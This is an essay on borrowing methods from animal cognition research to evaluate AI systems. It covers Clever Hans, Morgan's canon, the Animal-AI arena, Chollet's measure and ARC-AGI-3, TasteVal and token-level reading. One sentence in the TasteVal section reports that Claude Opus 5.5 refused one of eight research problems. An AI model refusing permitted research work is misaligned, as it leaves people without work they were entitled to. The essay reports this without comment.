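Researchers who study animals have long known that a test made for one kind of mind may not work on another. Burden gives the extreme example of a dog, which would score nothing on a valid human intelligence test, at least partly because it cannot read. Nobody would conclude from this that dogs have no intelligence. Comparative cognition, the field that compares the minds of different species, studies animals whose bodies and senses are unlike ours. Its researchers cannot explain a task to a crow or ask an octopus whether it understood, so they have to build apparatus that makes the task clear and take the animal's actions as its answer.

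Language models can read instructions, but a fluent reply does not prove that a model understood the question as the tester meant it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) argues that AI researchers should borrow the methods of animal research, because a poorly suited test can make a system appear to have a capability it lacks or hide one it has.

### Clever Hans and the distracted dogs

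Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, performed in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner asked for a sum, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. The owner was not cheating, and Hans could also answer strangers. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans usually failed. Questioners who knew the answer had been unknowingly making tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them. More sums of the usual kind would never have revealed this. Pfungst needed a test in which doing arithmetic and watching the questioner would lead to different answers.

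Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Some classifiers were more accurate than people on ordinary photographs but failed when researchers changed the images in ways too small for a person to notice. Research from 2019 suggested that the classifiers relied largely on textures and other surface patterns. In most photographs, a cat's fur and a cat's shape appear together, so a high score doesn't show which one the classifier used. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would separate shape from texture.

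Researchers made the opposite mistake with dogs in early tests of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. The experimenter put a reward in a small container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, so researchers concluded that they could not keep track of an object they could not see. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and they had kept track of it instead of the reward. Several independent tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

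Language models have made arithmetic mistakes for a similarly irrelevant reason. Suppose a model's tokens group digits in threes from the left. The model then receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 as 890 and 12, so the digits it has to add together are in mismatched groups. Commas make the groups line up, as in 1,234,567 and 89,012. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did much better at arithmetic once researchers reduced this problem, so a tester who had seen only the results without commas would have underestimated the models' ability.

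*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), a study of language models' executive functions, recommends looking for agreement between quite different experiments, because any one result may come from a quirk of the materials. The case for object permanence in dogs rests on such agreement, and ten more trials with the same container would have added little to it.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, still known among animal researchers as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's own dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by accident and slowly improve, but a visitor might have thought that it understood latches.

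For AI, the rule means a tester should check how well a simple method does before crediting a system with anything more. If a program that picks the longest option scores 60% on a multiple-choice test of planning, a model's score of 62% is no evidence that it can plan.

The most common objection to the canon is that it holds animals and machines to a standard that people would fail. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) borrow the term "anthropofabulation" for exaggerating what humans can do. For example, children do not reliably think of the seemingly simple step of bending a piece of wire into a hook until they are eight to ten years old.

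Adult humans can fail a test of understanding even when they understand what it tests. In the trap-tube task, the subject must get food out of a horizontal tube without letting it drop through a hole in the floor. As a check, the experimenter turns the tube over so that the hole is in the roof, where it is harmless. An animal that still avoids the hole seems to be following a habit rather than using an understanding of gravity. But some adult humans also avoid the hole, even though they understand gravity.

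Testers can deal with this objection by giving people the same task, including the checks, but many AI studies don't do this. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tests OpenAI models on a problem-solving task called the Lockbox and compares them with a strategy modelled on human reasoning, but acknowledges that real people might behave differently.

It is also unclear which explanations count as "lower" for a machine. A person would find it easier to learn a subject than to memorise thousands of exam answers, but for a language model memorising may be easier. A tester therefore has to consider what is easy for the particular system. If a simple explanation and a sophisticated one both fit the results, the canon is only a rule for which to assume for now. Finding out which is true requires a test on which they predict different results.

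### Tests that need no words

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated laboratory where computer programs can take versions of many animal tests. The program controls a small figure in a walled arena and usually receives pictures of what is in front of the figure. It earns points when the figure touches green and yellow balls, which stand in for food. The round ends in failure if the figure touches a red zone on the floor.

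The arena's test of object permanence holds the figure still while a ball drops behind a wall. Once the figure can move, the program must send it to a place where no ball is visible. If there are two walls, the current picture looks the same whichever wall hides the ball, so the program can choose correctly only by using earlier pictures. The test therefore separates keeping track of an object from seeing it. A language model with the earlier pictures in its context window can look back at them, as it can in tests of working memory, so it only has to work out where the ball went.

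In a detour task, the food is behind a transparent barrier, and the subject has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. A failure could mean that the subject cannot find the route or that it cannot resist heading straight for the food. Repeating the task with an opaque barrier helps distinguish these explanations, because the route is the same but the food is no longer in view. Another arena task tests restraint more directly. One green ball and then two yellow ones roll off a ramp, and touching the green one ends the round, so the best strategy is to leave it until last.

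Researchers often test spatial memory with a radial maze, which has food at the end of each of several arms. A rat that remembers where it has been enters each arm once. In a maze with eight arms, a rat that chose at random would visit on average

8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸), or about 5.3,

different arms in its first eight choices. A perfect score does not prove that the rat has a good memory, however, because it could simply take the next arm to the left each time. Experimenters can prevent this by closing some arms at first and then opening them all, so that the rat has to remember which ones it has already emptied. A program in a simulated maze needs the same check.

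Tests of causal reasoning and tool use require the subject to predict what an action will do. In the arena's trap-tube task, pushing one block would knock the ball into a red zone, while pushing the other would not. In its version of string-pulling, only a U-shaped block can drag the ball to safety. A program may have handled blocks before, but not in this arrangement, so a first success is more informative than a tenth. A guess between two blocks is right half the time, so testers also need many arrangements, with the correct block sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

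Number sense is the ability to judge quantities without counting in words. The usual test offers a choice between, for example, three pieces of food and six. The larger number normally takes up more space, so a careful tester includes trials in which the smaller number covers more area. In one arena task, the program has to choose between three balls that are out of sight and two that are visible. A system that does well at written arithmetic may still fail this task, because it first has to work out the quantities from what it sees.

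Animals cannot report that they are unsure, so researchers let them decline a test. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to be tested on picking it out from four pictures. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they were less accurate on those trials than when they had chosen to take it.

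Comparing chosen tests with forced ones is essential. Suppose a monkey remembers 60% of the pictures and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. On forced tests it will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, of the time. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it chooses, but if it declines at random, it will be right on 70% of them, however often it declines.

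The same design works for language models, and it measures part of what Google DeepMind's framework calls metacognition. It also needs forced questions, because a model that often declines may only be cautious. Like Clever Hans, a model could rely on a cue. It could learn that questions about obscure people are usually hard and decline them all, without any information about its own knowledge. A better test would use equally obscure questions, some of which the model can answer, and check whether it declines only the ones it can't.

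### Apes and children

Tests of this kind can produce a profile of abilities, and a well-known study shows why an average can mislead. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

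| Group | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues set out to test whether young children are better than chimpanzees at everything. The children had an advantage in only one of the two domains, and the researchers argue that a general advantage should have appeared in both. Averaging the domains with equal weight would give the children about 71% and the chimpanzees about 51%, which could suggest that the children were better at everything.

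The children and chimpanzees had matching scores in the physical domain, but they differed on individual tasks. The children were better at object permanence and at three tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting. The chimpanzees were better at following rewards as the experimenter moved them, at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach food.

The gap in the social domain may be partly due to the test. The experimenter was always a human, so only the children were reading signals from their own species. The children also had a parent in the room. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, which reduces their disadvantage but does not remove it. The same social skill might therefore produce a lower score in apes.

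*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a review, reports that researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and to parrots. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as apes. Monkeys and apes may be similar in these respects, or the tasks may be too coarse to detect the difference. The same uncertainty would arise if very different AI models got similar profiles on a set of tests.

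### Programs and children in the same arena

The Animal-AI laboratory opened with a contest in 2019. Its organisers wrote 300 tasks in ten levels, with three variants of each task, and adapted almost all of them from animal research. They gave the contestants the arena and its objects but kept the tasks secret. More than 60 teams entered, mostly with programs that learned by trial and error, and none of these were language models.

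Voudouris and colleagues later gave 40 of the tasks to children aged six to ten as an online game, and compared 52 of the children with 30 of the programs. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at collecting visible food and choosing between visible rewards. The children were significantly better on the other eight levels, with the largest gaps on object permanence and detours around obstacles. Both groups did badly at tool use.

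Small changes to the tests showed that some programs were using shortcuts. The programs' scores changed significantly when the walls and floor were given different colours, which should make no difference to a program that can find its way to a ball. The contest winner, Trrrrr, solved a maze when the ball was inside a Y-shaped fence but failed when the figure and the ball swapped places.

Trrrrr scored 48.8% of the points on the 40 tasks, and the runner-up, ironbar, scored 49.0%. Both totals were at the 22nd percentile of the children's totals, but their percentiles on individual levels often differed widely.

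| Level | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting food | 97th | 46th |
| Choosing between rewards | 38th | 72nd |
| Getting round obstacles | 12th | 4th |
| Coping with changed colours | 1st | 18th |
| Object permanence | 25th | 0th |
| Causal reasoning | 32nd | 21st |

With only four tasks per level, some of these gaps may be luck, but the two programs solved different sets of tasks to reach the same total. According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the original paper on the platform, such testing could separate capabilities that occur together in animals but may not in machines.

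The comparison with the children was not entirely fair. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, while the programs had trained for millions of steps in the same arena. The children's results also depended more on their experience with video games than on their age. A child who knew where the ball had gone could still fail to steer towards it.

The 2023 update of the platform included a program with hand-written rules, which headed for any food it detected and changed direction when it got stuck. It would have come 27th out of 64 in the contest. DreamerV3, an advanced learning program, would have come 25th, even though its training included a variant of every task. A respectable overall score is therefore weak evidence of object permanence or causal reasoning. By Morgan's canon, the evidence has to come from tasks that the hand-written rules cannot solve.

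### Language models in animal tests

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) connected three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to the arena and gave them the same 40 tasks. These 2024 models are several generations behind today's. At each turn, the model received a picture and wrote short commands, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward ten units. The models solved some of the easiest tasks and hardly any of the later ones. Children did better on every level, and the models never did better than the ten best contest programs. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

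Mecattaf and colleagues describe several obstacles that may have hidden what the models could do. A model received a new picture only after its commands had finished, so if it turned the figure all the way around, it could miss a ball to one side. It often steered the figure just past a ball and had to turn back. It could write at most 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children and contest programs could adjust their course continuously. As in the early tests on dogs, the models may have failed for reasons unrelated to physical reasoning. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest finer controls, or first training the models on simple navigation. If a model then failed only when the ball was hidden, poor steering could not explain the failure.

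*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested newer models on nine laboratory tasks for rats and mice, drawn as maps made of text characters. The models received general advice about pursuing rewards but no description of the goal, which they had to discover by trial and error. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, compared with a rough estimate of 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

The result is less decisive than it looks. For each task, Bugaud tried three ways of drawing the maze and counted only the model's best score. Using the overhead map alone lowers scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodents' score. The rodent figures are estimates from published learning curves and refer to animals at the end of their training. In the water maze, a rat has to learn where a platform is hidden underwater, but the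 text map marks the platform with a symbol, and a program that simply walked to the symbol succeeded every time.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the average. Rodents score about 70% on a radial maze with food in four of its eight arms. Opus 4.7 solved it every time, while the best of six smaller, downloadable models scored 10% and GPT-4.1 never solved it. The pattern reversed in the shuttle box, where an animal must cross to another compartment when a signal warns of a shock. Rats avoid the shock about 70% of the time. Most of the leading models did so only 10–40% of the time, but one of the smaller models reached 95%.

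A simple learning program that stores the value of each action in a table got 100% on the shuttle box and 0% on the mazes. Its average over all nine tasks was 31%, below that of random moves. Since this program can master the shuttle box, the leading models probably did not fail it for lack of a sophisticated capability. Bugaud suggests that they were slow to act when the rewards were uncertain, which would be a propensity rather than a capability. The setup also affects scores. One small model's overall score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on how many past moves it could see, how many moves it made at once and how the prompt was worded.

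### The same experiments for people and models

Newer projects give people and models the same experiments on a larger scale, though without animals. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format that can generate both a web page for human volunteers and a matching prompt for a model. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about objects, causes and other people. Many involve questions with no right answer, such as how much each of several people is to blame for an accident, so the researchers measured how closely the answers of 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, matched those of people.

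Their measure was R², the squared correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer. On experiments with text, the best model reached 0.59, while comparing two halves of the human sample gave 0.93. On experiments with video, the best model reached 0.43. Larger and more recent models matched people's answers more closely, but scores rose much more slowly than on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

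Such a score measures how closely a model's answers resemble people's, not how capable the model is. If people misjudge where a ball will land, a model that gets it right loses marks. R² also ignores some differences between the two sets of answers. Suppose people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100, and a model rates it at 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is perfect, so R² is 1, although the model gives higher ratings in every case and distinguishes less between the stories. Wu and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers.

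Games against an opponent have better and worse answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 184 people and two language models, GPT-5 and one from DeepSeek, play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that anticipated their moves to different depths. Language models choose some of the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors" more often than others, so the researchers renamed the choices J, Q and Z for the models and kept the rules the same. GPT-5 adapted to the different opponents and did better than the people, but the people had only three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason before answering.

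In a second game, which Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 also played, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Telling the models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised the average payoff of every model that the researchers tested both with and without the instruction. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher payoff does not necessarily show an ability to read the opponent. Across the groups of players, those that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped Gemini by making it less predictable.

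## Learning new tasks as a capability in itself

The programs that competed with children in the Animal-AI arena had trained there for millions of steps. Their scores measure how well they did the tasks after that practice, but not how quickly they would learn a new one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because they can learn little about a system from its skill at a fixed task.

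### How developers can buy skill

Developers can make a system better at a known task without making it better at learning. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess, or supply more practice. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough entries, the table could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, although it barely generalises.

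OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of the ability to learn in people than in AI systems. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other things.

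### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Skill is how well the system does after training. The other three quantities are measured relative to the amount of information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that information already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, and a slow learner that needs the same lesson repeatedly accumulates more of it. Generalisation difficulty is the share missing both from the system's starting state and from the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is close to zero if the test only repeats the training. The full definition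 averages over many tasks, weighting each by how much the tester values it.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task, with priors of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The faster learner needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, while the slower one needs 1.0 and scores 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33. A program that starts with the complete solution has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

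*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. That is enough to justify including learning in a capability profile, alongside other capabilities.

More seriously, nobody can calculate the formula's value for a large model. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Even a rough estimate of a language model's priors would require knowing which parts of its enormous training data were relevant to the task, and companies rarely disclose that data.

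As a practical substitute, Chollet proposes a test that requires only knowledge people seem to have from birth, such as object permanence, so that people and machines start from about the same place. But he adds that AI systems with more prior knowledge than this should not take such a test. A language model has absorbed far more than any newborn, and usually no one knows how much of that helps with a given puzzle.

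### From puzzles to games

The first version of Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Psychologists would call this a test of fluid intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps, so people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The ARC Prize foundation runs the tests. In December 2025, the highest score it had verified for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

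The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that models had become familiar with the format. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in one test, Gemini 3's written reasoning matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Keeping the test puzzles private does not prevent such familiarity, because a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning.

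ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To make rehearsal harder, the foundation published only 25 games and kept private another 110 with mostly different rules. It also checked new games for similarity to other games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

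The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the level score is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Trying everything therefore earns very little, but thinking between actions costs nothing.

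In Chollet's terms, the test measures skill and experience but not priors. Its novel games are meant to keep generalisation difficulty high.

The foundation reports that people can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The human baseline for each level also excludes anyone who failed that level. A score of 100% therefore matches the performance of a typical successful player, and many people would score less.

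### Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Models take the test in one of two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. The table combines the launch paper's figures with later results from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz reported the two standard-harness scores for November.

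| Month | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the four leading models tested at launch. ARC Prize does not name the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but it must differ from the standard one, with which the model scored 79%.

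### Whether the capability arrived or the test became familiar

Some of the improvement came from the harness rather than better learning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The Decoder reports that the model lost its reasoning after every action in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the gain from keeping the reasoning and condensing old context. ARC Prize defended its setup as a fair comparison between companies, but began reporting results from both kinds of setup in September.

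The March scores had also left out some ability. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, but that a harness designed around a few known games did not reliably help with others.

The results for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that the two harnesses test partly different capabilities. The model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted harness at every reasoning setting, including no extended reasoning, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness. It could evidently work out the games, so most of its losses in the standard harness must have come from information it failed to carry forward.

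Yet the best standard score also rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, so the models themselves improved greatly. Leaked games probably don't explain the rise, because ARC Prize ran these tests on private games, although there is a small risk of leakage whenever a company's servers process them. ARC Prize keeps another set more secure for an annual contest in which programs run offline. Tufa Labs won that contest with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The same team had won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, though on only three hidden games.

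Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for its test, but outsiders cannot inspect what companies used for training. Results on the earlier puzzles give some reason for suspicion. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the same month that it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. If the puzzles had measured a general ability to learn, models that did well on them should have done better on the games, even allowing for the extra exploration and memory that games require.

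There is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not rely on trial and error alone. In the adapted harness, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the rules and objects of each game. However, its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

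Both explanations may be partly right. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games could have learned how to explore an unfamiliar one, make guesses about its rules and test them. That would be a real capability, and it would explain good results on private games. But it might not extend to a new kind of task, and the practice would count as priors, which Chollet's formula includes but the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but does not claim that the model is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

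Researchers would get better evidence of whether models can learn new tasks by trying a new test format on models finished before developers knew about it. The leading models failed ARC-AGI-3 almost completely when it was new. If today's models did well on an equally unfamiliar successor, practice with the format would be a much weaker explanation for their success.

### Choosing which experiments to run

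An ARC-AGI-3 player sees the result of every action immediately. In scientific research, a single trial can take hours, so learning efficiently depends on choosing the right trials. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this capability with eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and another AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This agent is the same in every run, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. After each experiment, the model decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one specialised chip or 120 hours have passed. When one model did both jobs, its result was about the same as with the fixed agent, so splitting the work does not seem to have hidden its ability.

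The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the eight problems and refused the other.

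Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. These trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows over time. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a slightly better researcher may reach the same score in half the time. A multiplier of 2 may therefore reflect only a small difference in the final result.

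The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as final, and it found none with an essential component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so this isn't evidence that the experts were more original.

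These problems were tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The models also did not have to decide which problem was worth studying. *rTaste* (2026) points out this difference, because its own agents start from a published paper and choose what to test.

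### Learning that lasts

A model's parameters stay fixed while it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, so it retains the rules it learns only as long as they stay in its context window or its notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that learns entirely in this way. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

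Such files can outlast the session if a developer keeps them, and whether they count as the system's own memory depends on what the tester considers part of the system. They are useful for rules that fit in a sentence, but less so for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging whether an essay is any good.

Changing a model's parameters does not guarantee lasting learning. In 2024 the best contest systems reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters during the test. A developer can discard those adjustments as soon as the model has solved a puzzle.

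Chollet's definition does not cover lasting learning. For simplicity, it assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, although Chollet says that researchers could extend it to learning over a lifetime. ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal have the same limit. Human testers played each ARC-AGI-3 game once, and models attempted each TasteVal problem six times without learning from one run to the next. A system could therefore do very well on both tests and still score zero for long-term memory storage, the score GPT-5 received in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

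To test lasting learning, researchers could adapt the Monday-to-Friday memory test from an earlier section, teaching the system a new game instead of a list of facts. They would compare the system with an identical copy that had never played. If the copy needed 100 actions and the system that played on Monday needed 40, Monday's learning would have saved 60 actions. They could then remove the system's notes and repeat the test to see whether the learning was stored anywhere else. They should also change the layout but keep the rules, because the system could solve the original layout by replaying saved moves, without understanding the game. If the system had learned by changing its parameters, researchers would also need to check its older skills, since training a network on new material can damage them.

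## Capabilities that may be peculiar to machines

Most of the tests described so far are based on things people or animals do. Burnell and colleagues drew their list of ten faculties from research on people, but they think AI systems are certain to develop capabilities outside that list, and that some already have. Their examples are generating images directly and perceiving through LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. They also count text perception, the direct reading of tokens, as a separate sense.

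### Three conditions for a new capability

A candidate capability should meet three conditions before it is listed separately in a capability profile. Systems must differ in it, or it cannot help anyone choose between them. It must predict something that known capabilities do not, a property psychologists call incremental validity. And no test made for people or animals should already measure it.

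Incremental validity is the hardest to show. Suppose known capabilities account for 70% of the variation in how well models proofread, and adding a test of letter recognition raises that to 78%. Researchers have to check this gain on models they did not use to fit the prediction, because adding any measure, even a column of random numbers, improves the fit to the data already used.

If we consider only capabilities that no existing test measures, we exclude familiar capabilities at unusual levels. A model that can write in a hundred languages far surpasses any person, but a tester can measure this ability by giving the model an ordinary language exam in each language.

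By these conditions, two of DeepMind's examples, LiDAR perception and image generation, look less new. People have no LiDAR, but bats judge distances from the echoes of their own calls, and biologists have tested how precisely they do it. AI systems differ mostly in whether they have the sensor, which a buyer can learn from the specification. Recognising a cyclist in the readings is object recognition with an unusual input. A person has to draw a picture by hand, while an image generator produces it directly. Burnell and colleagues distinguish producing an output well from deciding what to produce, and only the means of production is new here. Drawing tests already measure the skill of deciding where everything goes in a picture, although they measure it together with control of the hand.

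### Reading text as tokens

One proposed capability is recovering letters, spaces and their positions from tokens. A person sees the letters of a word, but a language model receives a number that stands for the whole word or a piece of it, and must have learned which letters that number represents.

AI systems differ in how they divide text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude divides "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok divide it into five. *SyntaxBench* (2026) shows the effect of such divisions on tasks such as counting characters and extracting part of a string by position. It compared English text with random strings in 197 cases and found a difference too large for chance in 25. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, though a person would be unlikely to find them easier. Random strings break into shorter tokens,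 averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters from the model. None of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode solved extraction by position, and longer reasoning sometimes worsened a model's results on character tasks.

Some of this matters outside puzzles. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) contains ten practical tasks that need little complex reasoning, so a failure points to trouble reading characters. The paper mentions text-based maps and structured tables as applications. The rodent mazes in the previous sections were also text maps, and some of the models that got lost in them may have misread the map.

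Letter knowledge may help more widely. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the numerical code for each token, and scores rose across model sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling. But if the change makes a model better at everything, a general score would already reflect it. There is still no demonstration that two models with the same general level, but different skill with characters, differ at some useful job.

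A human spelling test also comes close. A child hears "necessary" as a whole word and has to produce its letters from memory, which is roughly what a model has to do with a token. The comparison doesn't hold for random strings, spaces and table columns, which nobody learns to spell.

### Solving problems without written steps

Models usually do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. One capability that may be peculiar to machines is completing a series of dependent steps before writing anything, measured by how many steps the model can complete. Tests of this usually chain facts together. For example, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" immediately, a model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down the age.

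A model that appears to combine two facts may have seen them together in training, so researchers must rule out this shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used real facts in unlikely combinations, chosen so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

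GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. With three facts, their scores fell to 3.9%, 7% and 34%. With four, every model was at or near chance. If each extra link succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would solve 36% of the three-fact questions, close to its actual score, and 22% of the four-fact ones. Its failure on the four-fact questions suggests a limit on how many facts it can link, beyond the effect of accumulated errors. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

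Gemini's 60% also depended on filler text in the prompt. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini's score on two-fact questions rose from 46% to 60%, and Opus 4's rose from 17% to 31%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more tokens over which to compute. Evaluators therefore have to report how much filler the model received along with its score.

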